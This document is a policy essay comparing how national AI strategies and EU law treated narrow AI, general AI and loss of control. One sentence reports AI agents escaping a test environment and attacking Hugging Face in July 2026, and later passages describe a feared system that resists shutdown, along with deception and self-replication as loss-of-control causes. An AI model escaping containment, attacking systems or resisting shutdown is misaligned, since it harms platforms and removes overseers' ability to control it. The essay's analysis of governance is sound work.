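Narrow and general AI differ in how many kinds of task a system can do and in how well it does them. A system can do many kinds of task poorly, or only a few kinds well.

AlphaGo was clearly narrow, because it played Go very well and did nothing else. Its successor, AlphaZero, is slightly harder to classify. In 2017, DeepMind used one learning method to train separate programs for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and each beat the leading program in its game. Each trained program was narrow, but the method was not tied to any one game. A government that looked only at finished products would have missed the method, which was the more important development.

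Even the minimum for what counts as AI has changed. NITI Aayog's example of narrow AI was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. According to Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the Commission's definition of AI now excludes programs that assess chess positions by classical heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb. Deep Blue worked largely that way, so it would probably not count as AI under EU law. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation had warned that definitions of AI often change with what is technologically possible.

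The main difficulty for these strategies came with GPT-3, a language model that Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They had trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, but if a user typed a few examples of a new task, such as translations or sums, it could often continue the pattern with no further training. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. People asked to judge whether a person or the model had written a short news article did barely better than chance.

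GPT-3 was too broad for the European experts' definition of narrow AI, which covers systems that perform "one or few specific tasks", and far too unreliable for their definition of general AI. It also met only part of the American draft's test for general ability, because it could attempt tasks in many domains but did not perform them at a human level. When Vought signed the final memorandum six months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, he still described AI in terms of specialized tasks.

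GPT-3 also bears on the Norwegian strategy's claim that research on weak AI does not necessarily bring general AI closer. It does not strictly refute the claim, because of the word "necessarily". But training on a single narrow task, predicting text, had produced unexpectedly broad abilities once the developers used enough data and computing power, so the claim was a poor reason to ignore progress in narrow AI.

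The models that companies sell in 2026 are even harder to call narrow. One model can write software, interpret an image, draft a contract and operate a computer through a long series of steps. The same model may fail at something most people find easy, and researchers disagree about whether to call it general AI. A government concerned with control does not need to settle that question, because AI agents can get out of a test environment without matching people at every cognitive task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

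### How general-purpose models entered EU law

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit decisions.

Such a law is awkward to apply to a model built for no particular use. Suppose a small company builds a program on top of a large language model to screen job applications. The company would have to document how the model's training data were chosen and checked, but only the model's developer knows that, and the developer could reply that it never built a hiring tool.

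Negotiators noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021, Slovenia was chairing the Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws, and proposed an article that would have exempted most general-purpose systems. The Council reversed course in December 2022 and proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to these systems. The European Parliament proposed its own set of duties in June 2023. That November, Germany, France and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct, partly because they feared the rules would hold back European companies. The Council and Parliament reached a compromise in December.

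The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. It defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Lawyers can apply this definition without comparing a model to a person or asking whether it has a mind. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

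The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. By OpenAI's estimates, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took about half as many as GPT-3, but it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any written task. Computing power is therefore a poor test of how general a model is, and the Act uses the threshold only to judge how dangerous an already general model might be. Even for that purpose the threshold is a rough guide, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

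In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The experts defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes they listed include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in the model's goals, but not consciousness.

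The American research plan of 2016 had included some of these causes, but only as research topics. The code requires companies to test for them, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and withhold or add safeguards to any model that exceeds that limit. Its main weakness is that companies mostly set their own limits. Signing is also voluntary, although a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

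### The case for the old definitions

One advantage of the narrow definitions was that they described the systems people were using. In August 2020 the Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Strategic guidelines for developing AI-solutions* still described AI as performing only "very strictly limited, predetermined tasks", and suggested that "support intelligence" would often be a better name. GPT-3 was three months old and very few organisations had access to it, so this was a fair account of the AI that a ministry could buy.

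Limiting strategies to narrow AI also kept rules enforceable. A regulator can obtain a bank's loan records and check whether its software treats men and women differently. In 2018, a rule on general AI would have given regulators nothing to inspect, and company lawyers could have argued indefinitely about what it covered. The EU could later write a workable rule for general-purpose models partly because such models existed by then, whereas nobody in 2018 would have known to set a threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

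Governments also did not expect their definitions to be permanent. Germany planned to develop its strategy further in early 2020. Norway set no fixed period for its strategy and intended to evaluate and adjust it at suitable intervals.

These are good reasons to leave general AI out of a law, because a court has to be able to tell what the law covers. They are weaker reasons to leave it out of a strategy, which also determines what a government studies and monitors. The German Federal Government had already promised to set up an AI observatory. Its staff could have written a page each year on progress towards "strong" AI with little effort and without a legally enforceable definition.

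## Strategies that did not mention the subject

Some governments seem to have left general AI, superintelligence and loss of control out of their strategies altogether, unlike those that limited their strategies to narrow AI and so showed that the drafters knew about general AI. Such omissions are hard to confirm, because a single sentence deep in a long plan would count as a mention, and most people who compare national strategies are looking for something else.

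### How to check a document

The only reliable way to check that a strategy did not mention the subject is to search its full text for several terms. A search for "artificial general intelligence" alone would miss every document that used "strong AI", "human-level AI" or "the singularity" instead. A reasonable English list also includes "superintelligence", "extinction", "existential", "catastrophe", "self-improvement", "alignment" and "control".

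Translators may choose their own words for these ideas or shorten a text, so it is best to search the original as well. The Swedish plan, for example, exists in English and in Swedish, as Näringsdepartementet's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens* (2018). The table gives some starting terms in the languages of the strategies discussed below.

| Language | General AI | Strong AI | Loss of control |
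|---|---|---|---|
| French | intelligence artificielle générale | IA forte | perte de contrôle |
| Swedish | generell AI | stark AI | förlora kontrollen |
| Danish | generel kunstig intelligens | stærk kunstig intelligens | miste kontrollen |
| Finnish | yleinen tekoäly | vahva tekoäly | hallinnan menetys |
| Spanish | inteligencia artificial general | IA fuerte | pérdida de control |
| Japanese | hanyō jinkō chinō | tsuyoi AI | seigyo funō |
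| Korean | beomyong ingong jineung | gang-ingong jineung | tongje sangsil |

A text search can miss a term because of grammar or layout. In Finnish, "of strong AI" is *vahvan tekoälyn*, which a search for *vahva tekoäly* would miss. The English version of the Swedish plan has narrow columns that split "artificial" into "artifici-" and "al". It helps to remove the hyphens at the ends of lines first and to search for short stems such as "extinct" and "singular".

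Many keyword matches are false positives. "Long-term" usually describes investment, and "safety" mostly means that a product works reliably. "Human control" tends to concern weapons or single decisions, such as whether a person reviews a rejected loan application. "Losing control" can be misleading too. In a later report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission warned that the country might "risk losing control of our future", but it was worried about French prosperity and independence in competition with the United States and China.

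### Sweden, page by page

The Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018) has only eight pages of text, so a reader can check all of it. None of the English search terms appears in the relevant sense. "Strong AI" appears once, where the ministry asks for "a strong AI component" in non-technical degree programmes, and "long-term" describes the country's supply of knowledge and expertise.

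The passages on risk might still cover the subject in other words, so they need reading too. They describe how biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use could lead to discrimination, financial damage and harm to democracy. They also mention new kinds of cyberattack, and the choice a driverless car faces when every option might injure someone.

The strategy comes closest to discussing control of AI in one sentence of its research chapter, where the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation wrote that developers must design AI systems carefully "to prevent them from doing harm". For this reason, it recommended that companies and public bodies work with universities through joint projects or staff exchanges. This is sensible advice for ordinary reliability, and nothing in the surrounding text suggests that the ministry meant anything more ambitious.

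Sweden's strategy does not mention general AI, although its description of AI would include it. In a footnote, the ministry wrote that AI has no single accepted definition but that the term generally refers to "intelligence demonstrated by machines". Germany, by contrast, defined AI in a way that excluded general AI.

### The Villani report

Searching the French report for the obvious terms can mislead. Its chapter "How Do We Stay in Control?" is about predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Its comment on superintelligent machines is in the introduction, which contains neither "general AI" nor "superintelligence".

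In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) wrote that the "wildest, most alarming and far-fetched fantasies" had always accompanied AI. He said that new applications were feeding fears based on ideas such as the omnipotence of AI and "the myth of Singularity", and that some of the most prominent people in the field had promoted these views. He connected the views with the dominance of Silicon Valley, which he thought encouraged the belief that technology can develop in only one way. If foreign companies shaped AI on their own, he argued, France and Europe would have to accept their vision.

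This argument concerns political independence. It may justify suspicion of the people who talk about the singularity, but it does not show that they are wrong. It also applies poorly to Bostrom and Hawking, who both worked at British universities. The White House had at least offered premises that readers could test, while Villani used the word "myth" without explaining which part of the idea was mythical.

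He did take the fantasies seriously as a cultural force. He thought fiction sometimes influenced the long-term objectives of AI research, and he included short stories by two science fiction authors in the report. In *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kyrou (2018) thought the observation about research and fantasy applied perfectly to the Californian technology giants.

The chapter on control comes closer to the subject than its topics suggest. Villani considered a weapon that could adapt to any situation as a person would. He wrote that many experts thought this was very unlikely and a long way off, although it seemed to be what worried the public most. Although he also thought the singularity was a myth, he suggested that France explore technical safeguards for autonomous weapons, such as a means of making them abandon a mission or destroy themselves.

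In his chapter on opening AI's "black box", Villani also admitted that nobody could yet guarantee in advance how a machine learning system would perform. He proposed that experts audit such systems, for example by sending a recruitment website large numbers of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers. Such audits work well for discrimination, where the auditors know what they are looking for and the company can correct the program afterwards.

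### Ten strategies

The next table applies the check to ten governments. Only the Swedish entry is based on a complete text, in translation. The French entry is based on the introduction and ethics chapters of the English version, which are enough to show that the report mentioned the subject. The other eight are based on summaries or official statements of goals.

For Finland and Denmark, these summaries include the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Finnish strategy dates from October 2017. Its English edition, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), followed that December. The goals for Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Spain come from *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024), which compares leading nations' strategies.

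| Document | Date | Terms found | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | March 2017 | None among its goals: researchers, research centres, a national research community, and the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI | Not established |
| Finland, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* | October 2017 | None in its stated aim of leading in the application of AI | Not established |
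| France, Villani report | March 2018 | "Singularity", "fantasies" | Dismissed as a myth |
| Sweden, *National approach to artificial intelligence* | 2018 | None, apart from false matches | Silent |
| European Union, Coordinated Plan | December 2018 | None among its main areas: investment, data, talent and trust | Not established |
| Denmark, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* | March 2019 | None among its goals, which include ethics, research and business growth | Not established |
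| Japan, *AI for Everyone* | June 2019 | None among its goals, which include education, data, digital government and ethics | Not established |
| South Korea, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2019 | None among its goals, which include infrastructure and the use of AI across industry | Not established |
| Singapore, *National AI Strategy* | November 2019 | None among its goals, which include national projects, talent, data and a trusted environment | Not established |
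| Spain, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* | November 2020 | None among its goals, which include research and a national data office | Not established |

These eight strategies may also omit the subject. When Denmark launched its strategy, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development and use* (2019) described AI as the software behind apps, search engines and facial recognition. The European Commission lists "a common ethical and human-centred basis for AI" first among the Danish strategy's objectives. Neither description suggests an interest in superintelligence.

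But summaries of goals have missed passages on the subject. Tjondronegoro included the American research plan of 2019, which has two sentences on recursive self-improvement, and the British strategy of 2021, whose drafters took the risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. The summary of the American plan's goals covers long-term research investment and shared datasets, and the British one covers skills, computing power, finance and governance. Neither mentions general AI or self-improving machines, so someone who relied on them would have wrongly listed both countries as not mentioning the subject.

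### What comparative studies can detect

The larger surveys have the same problem. CIFAR's two reports sorted strategies under eight headings, none of which covers long-term safety. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, coded plans for five outcomes: research, data, algorithmic ethics, governance and the use of AI in public services. It found that nearly all governments wanted more research and better access to data. Democracies emphasized ethics and governance more than authoritarian states did, and democracies with less developed technology emphasized them most.

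This scheme had no category for catastrophic risk. A plan that discussed human extinction could at most have received a mark for ethics or governance, as could a plan that discussed only biased loan decisions. The scheme's results therefore can't show which plans discussed catastrophic risk.

Tjondronegoro avoided fixed categories by using Leximancer, a program that finds the most prominent concepts in a collection of texts. The sample was 14 countries that ranked highly on AI research, adoption and government readiness. The top five concepts for each country made a combined list of 60, which the program grouped into four themes. The central theme, "data", overlapped with the other three.

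This method can discover topics that the researcher did not expect, but only if the drafters wrote about them often. A strategy may use the word "data" on every page but warn about general AI in a single sentence. The texts that the program analysed included the American and British passages, but neither passage was long enough to affect the themes.

For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and coded 74 national strategies, 35 of them from 2017 to 2020, and three regional ones. They based their codes on patterns that recurred across the strategies, then reread each strategy to see which codes applied. Support for national research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, and human rights as a goal in only 23.

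The list of codes includes none for general AI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. Since the codes came from the texts, this is some evidence that the subject was rare. A theme that appeared in twenty strategies would probably have received its own code, since even uncommon ideas such as collective debate did. But a passage on loss of control could have been counted under "Ensure Safety and Security" or "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks", along with passages on data breaches and faulty products, and the published totals don't separate them.

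Faveri and Bhasin also excluded 11 strategies that were not in English. That is reasonable in a study of general trends, but it is a serious limitation for anyone checking whether a particular government ever raised the subject.

These studies are useful for answering the questions their researchers asked. To count mentions of general AI, someone would have to add a code for it and test the method on documents where the answer is known. A method that misses the American and British passages cannot reliably show that Finland's strategy does not mention the subject.

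### Africa after ChatGPT

A study of more recent strategies did include a suitable category. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the full text of national strategies and frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union, as well as 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026. They distinguished two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety covers the harms of existing systems, such as disinformation and biased algorithms. "Structural" safety covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare.

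All 14 strategies strongly emphasized economic development. The researchers rated attention to safety as high in only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. Governments that discussed safety mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and structural concerns were "largely absent".

Iluobe and Selvan's study is better evidence than the larger surveys that the strategies did not mention the subject, because the researchers were looking for it. One weakness is that structural safety combines several different worries, and they published no separate result for systems with the wrong goals. By their own account, Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of technology platforms as problems, and both are close to the concentration of power. Their conclusion that structural risks seem to receive "no attention at all" is therefore too strong,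 though their milder wording is probably right.

One explanation for the omission is that governments short of money for schools, hospitals and electricity regard AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already harming people in Africa. This is a good argument about immediate safety problems but a weaker one about loss of control, since a faked recording in a Kenyan election campaign does not show that uncontrollable AI is near.

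Iluobe and Selvan point out that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit into existing law. Loss of control has neither advantage, and no African government could prevent it alone when companies elsewhere build the most capable systems. A ministry might reasonably leave the problem to the countries where those companies are based. Iluobe and Selvan see a drawback in this, because others then write the rules. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

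The governments behind these recent omissions were probably aware of the subject. By 2023, newspapers all over the world were carrying warnings about AI and extinction. In 2026 the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." He had evidently heard that AI was a cause for worry, but he was more worried about falling behind.

### What silence can mean

Ignorance is not a very convincing explanation for the omission in Sweden's 2018 strategy either. Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, were both born in Sweden. Somebody in the ministry had probably heard of the debate, but the drafters may never have discussed it.

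Drafters who left the subject out may have thought fears about artificial general intelligence were foolish. Villani's report expressed that disbelief openly, and others may have shared his opinion without seeing any need to print it. It is equally possible that they took the fears seriously but considered them irrelevant to their task. The Swedish ministry wanted to set an overall direction and identify the conditions for using AI, and noted that most leading AI research took place abroad.

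Canada's strategy more clearly had a limited remit, since it was mainly a programme for funding researchers. Two of the scientists most closely associated with the new institutes, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, had signed the 2015 open letter calling for research to keep AI systems under control. If the strategy did omit the subject, the omission would be weak evidence of what the people around it believed.

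A government may also deal with a subject in another document, as the United States did with its research plan. Faveri and Bhasin found that only 15 of the 74 strategies they studied had national security as a goal, and they suggest this is because many governments cover AI in separate security strategies. Russia, China and Japan all produced official documents that took strong AI or the control of AI seriously, so a reader who checked only one document from each country could easily get the wrong impression.

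A national AI strategy that does not mention catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence is only weak evidence that the government dismissed such fears, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government is equally likely to dismiss the fears or to take them seriously. If it dismisses them, there is a 90% chance that its strategy will not mention them. If it takes them seriously, the chance is still 80%, because it may assign the problem to another department or see no place for it in an industrial plan. If the strategy does not mention the fears, the probability that the government dismissed them rises from 50% to about 53%.

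A strategy's silence on a subject is good evidence of what the government committed itself to do. A strategy that never mentions loss of control assigns no office to study it and sets aside no money for it. Sweden's plan and Villani's introduction therefore had much the same practical effect, although only Villani's introduction made a claim that critics could dispute.

Drafts, minutes and replies to consultations could show why a strategy does not mention a subject. The House of Lords committee published its evidence, but when a ministry publishes only the finished strategy, researchers have no such documents to consult.

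## Documents that took loss of control or strong AI seriously

A few official texts from Russia, China, Japan and the European Union discussed strong AI or the control of AI systems. The texts that described the danger most plainly generally had the least legal force. Those that bound government departments either made strong AI a goal or called for AI to be "controllable", a word with several meanings.

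### Russia's plan to build strong AI

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

Russia's strategy, like Germany's a year earlier, distinguishes weak from strong AI. It describes strong AI as able to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. Germany's strategy uses the distinction to leave strong AI out, but Russia's makes strong AI a scientific goal. Paragraph 30 directs basic research towards fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)". Paragraph 31 asks for state support to make Russia a leader in "prospective" AI techniques, which the strategy defines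 as including techniques for developing strong AI.

The Russian president's original 2019 decree, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации*, uses the term *универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект* ("universal (strong) artificial intelligence"). The definition requires such a machine to think (*мыслить*), so it is unclear whether a machine that did every task well without thinking as people do would count.

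Paragraph 9 of the Russian strategy acknowledges that creating strong AI might lead to "negative consequences" as well as positive changes, which is more than most governments wrote. But it attributes these consequences to "the social and technological changes that accompany the development" of AI. That phrase describes mass unemployment at least as well as it describes a machine that people cannot stop, and the original Russian is no more specific.

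The Russian strategy also touches on control in paragraph 8, on machine learning, which says that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, so people may doubt their results and reject them. The Russian verb is slightly stronger than CSET's "rejected" and means that a person cancels or overrules the result. A safety engineer might consider it useful that people can overrule a system they do not understand, but the strategy mentions it to explain why trust in AI was low, and warns that the lack of understanding could hold back the technology.

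The strategy sets three priorities for basic research:

- simulating biological decision-making, such as that of a bee swarm or an ant hill
- systems that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives
- systems that break difficult tasks into parts on their own

The priorities include self-teaching and independent planning, which would make AI less dependent on people, but they include no research on keeping such systems under control. American officials had also recommended research towards general AI, but their plan listed ways to keep self-improving systems safe.

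The strategy makes some principles obligatory, including preventing and minimizing the risks of negative consequences. That rule is so general that it would be hard to show an official had broken it, and the strategy also warns, in paragraph 48, that excessive regulation could slow AI down. Paragraph 57, which is more practical, orders research to forecast the development of AI and its social and ethical aspects, and requires decision-makers to take the results into account. Forecasters who saw strong AI approaching would have had a formal way to tell the government.

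### China's development plan

China's 2017 plan is best known for a phrase about control, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *China's ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)*, translated as "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The phrase ends a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI. The dangers listed before it are changes in employment, effects on law and social ethics, violations of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. The translation has "social theories" where the original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), has 伦理, which means ethics.

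A later passage on safety supervision says that officials should focus on AI's effect on jobs in the near term and its effect on social ethics in the long term. In British and American debates, "long-term concerns" usually meant superintelligence, but the State Council used similar words to refer to social ethics.

The State Council also called for more research on major problems that all countries share, such as safety supervision and 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation", a phrase that comes closer to the fears of Bostrom and Hawking. 异化 is the standard Chinese translation of Karl Marx's term for the things people make coming to dominate them. In that sense, "robot alienation" would be a good name for loss of control. But 异化 can also simply mean turning into something different, and the State Council did not explain the phrase.

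The plan also listed data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI as a research topic, in a box on basic theory. Elsewhere, the State Council called for "hybrid-enhanced intelligence", which would combine people and machines and learn and think at close to or above the human level. Work in this field was to keep a "human in the loop". The drafters therefore expected people to take part in at least some of the superhuman intelligence they wanted, which may be one reason they did not discuss losing control of it.

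The plan's extensive practical safety measures included platforms for testing algorithms, a monitoring and early warning system, solutions for emergencies in complex settings, and supervision of both design and use. The plan called for China to be able to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025. Officials could use many of these measures against a system that was escaping human control, but the plan did not connect any of them with general AI.

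### Two sets of principles in 2019

On 25 May 2019, a group of Chinese institutes and universities released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The last of the fifteen principles encourages continuous research on "the potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence", and says people should consider "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

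The Beijing AI Principles named the risks of strong AI at least as directly as any other major Chinese text of the period. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) described them as more substantial than the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), partly because they acknowledged these risks, but noted that they lacked concrete steps for putting them into practice.

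The principles are only partly non-governmental. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which led the release, had the backing of the science ministry and the city government, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) listed among the publishers an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles did not bind these companies, but dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy afterwards would have been awkward for them.

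23 days later, a Chinese government committee, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, published its own eight principles in *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). According to the document, the office responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee. The eighth principle, in DigiChina's English version, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), is that people should keep studying the "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", try to foresee them, and make sure that the technology's development stays beneficial to society.

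This is close to the last of the Beijing principles, but it does not mention general AI or superintelligence. According to New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, Zeng Yi was also a member of the government committee, along with people from JD.com and Megvii. Perhaps his colleagues removed the most controversial words from his idea before it went into the government text. The government principles also went through online consultation and several rounds of expert discussion, so someone else may have chosen the milder wording.

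The Chinese text of the principles that Sun Yat-sen University reprinted ends with benefit to "humanity" (人类), while DigiChina's translation has "society". "Humanity" fits a worry about catastrophe a little better, but both words also fit ordinary concerns about fairness and jobs.

AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the eight principles as "aspirational". They include no penalties, and the principle on more advanced AI does not assign the research to anyone.

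### What "controllable" meant

A driverless bus can be controllable in three senses. To an engineer, it is controllable if it reliably does what its makers specified, such as stopping at red lights. A government may call it controllable if officials can inspect its software, order changes or take it off the road. People have control of the bus itself only if someone can stop it while it is moving and it does nothing to prevent them. A foreign company's bus might drive perfectly and stop at the press of a button even if the company refused to show the transport ministry its software.

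Chinese officials had often used the word "controllable" to mean under government control. In 2014, the country's banking regulator told banks that "secure and controllable" technology should make up at least 75% of their information technology by 2019. Foreign companies feared this meant Chinese products. In the 2017 plan, the State Council used the same phrase, 安全可控, when it called for China to lead in theory, take the commanding heights in technology and keep applications secure and controllable. The plan also described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, because it could detect changes in what groups of people think and feel. The State Council evidently wanted the state to control AI and to use it to help control society.

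In the plan's best-known phrase, the State Council called for controllable *development*. It wanted the government to be able to guide the whole AI industry, but a government could guide the industry closely and still lose control of a system the industry built.

The 2019 expert committee described the AI systems themselves as controllable. It asked developers to keep improving transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. Because it listed controllability separately from reliability, it must have meant something more by the term. It also wanted people to be able to audit, supervise and trace AI systems. The committee was much clearer in its ethical norms of September 2021, which said that people have the right to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control.

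The Beijing principles of May 2019 use "controllable" in a sense closer to the engineer's. They call for more mature, robust, reliable and controllable systems to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings. This principle should prevent accidents such as a factory robot breaking down and damaging a wall. Zeng and his colleagues addressed superintelligence in a separate principle.

### Japan's list of risks

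Japanese officials classified the risks more precisely. In 2016, an expert panel at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications studied what could happen when AI systems connect with one another over networks. Its June report divided the risks into those concerning how systems function and those concerning people's rights and interests. It put loss of control in the first group, with security breaches, network failures and opaque behaviour.

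The classification makes loss of control a possible problem for any networked system, so officials could work on it without first settling whether general AI was possible or when it would arrive. Knight Capital's faulty trading program would have fitted the category well.

The panel used the term *seigyo sōshitsu* (制御喪失), so a search for *seigyo funō*, another common Japanese phrase for something out of control, would have missed it.

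In April 2016, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight proposed principles for AI developers, including controllability, at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. On controllability, the ministry's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* of July 2017 advised developers to try to assess the risks in advance, for example by testing a system in a laboratory or other closed environment before release. Developers should also consider whether people could monitor the system and, if necessary, shut it down, disconnect it from networks or repair it.

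The guidelines suggest that "other trustworthy AI systems" might do some of this supervision. This is reasonable for systems that act too fast for people to follow, but the guidelines do not explain how to establish that the supervising system is itself trustworthy.

The Japanese government meant the guidelines for discussion with other countries, and no company had to follow them. Even so, Preferred Networks, one of Japan's best-known machine learning companies, left the panel during the drafting because it thought the guidelines would hamper research. Its departure shows one reason governments might avoid the subject, since even voluntary advice on control could lose them the cooperation of industry.

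### Humanity's survival in the European Parliament

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, proposed a resolution on robotics to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. In one of the recitals, the opening statements of reasons, she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. She added that, unless people prepared for this, it could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and, as a result, perhaps also its ability to "be in charge of its own destiny" and ensure "the survival of the species".

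Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The adopted recital stated only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Members had removed the earlier version's timeframe of a few decades and its warnings about loss of control and human survival, so the recital no longer indicated whether surpassing human intelligence would be good or bad.

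The resolution does not explain the change. A plausible reason is that most of the text concerns practical questions, such as who should pay when a robot injures someone, and members could agree on these without agreeing about extinction. Delvaux's complaint after the vote was about a different matter. She was disappointed that the parties on the right had refused to consider possible job losses.

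Parliament nevertheless kept the requirement for human control, and the adopted text calls it essential to guarantee that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Members had deleted the most alarming reason for control, but they still thought it necessary for other reasons. This is sensible, because a surgical robot needs an off switch even if it never becomes more intelligent than a human.

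The resolution's annexes include a code of conduct for robotics engineers, which calls reversibility a necessary condition of controllability. It says a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo, and how, so that its user can return to an earlier state. A model licence, also annexed, says designers should include kill switches. These are good precautions for a warehouse robot, but Bostrom feared that a very capable system would have reasons to prevent people from switching it off.

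A resolution of this kind can ask the European Commission to propose a law but cannot require it to, so Delvaux's original recital would not have been binding even if it had stayed in the text.

### A footnote in the EU ethics guidelines

The Commission's expert group on AI, which also wrote the EU definition paper, published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018. The section on critical concerns included longer-term ones, such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence". The group thought these still seemed to belong to the very distant future, but that the possible impact and the uncertainty were great enough to warrant regular assessment.

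The European experts made a better argument than the 2016 White House report. Both expected general AI to be far away, but the European experts recognized that they could be wrong, and regular assessments take little effort and would help find out.

In the final version of 8 April 2019, the experts kept the call for regular assessments but moved the examples of long-term concerns to a footnote, so the main text mentions such concerns without naming any. In the footnote, they wrote that some people consider general AI and superintelligence to be examples, while many others believe them to be unrealistic.

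The draft explains much of the change. In it, the experts admitted that they had not agreed on how concerning the items in the section were, and they asked the public for comments. The 52 members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, but also many company representatives. They could all accept a footnote that reported both opinions.

One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the negotiations in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that April. He had wanted the guidelines to include "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out. One of these was AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, members from industry opposed the idea, and the red lines became "critical concerns". He was on the losing side and may have exaggerated the role of companies, but the disagreement recorded in the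 draft supports his account.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the Commission did not adopt them as its own position. The experts did not say who should carry out the regular assessments.

### Money, institutions and rules

Russia's decree was the only one of these texts that tied money directly to a strategy for building strong AI. It orders the government to set aside funds in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030 and to create a federal project on AI. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022) reports that later policies provided funding and identified who would receive it, though a Russian think tank was pessimistic and recommended vastly more. The money was for AI as a whole, and the decree sets aside none specifically for strong AI or for research on controlling it.

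Russian officials have since written more about general systems. Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, and DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) lists a definition of strong AI among the additions. In July 2026 he signed a law on large AI models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law covers programs that have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can do many intellectual tasks at a human level.

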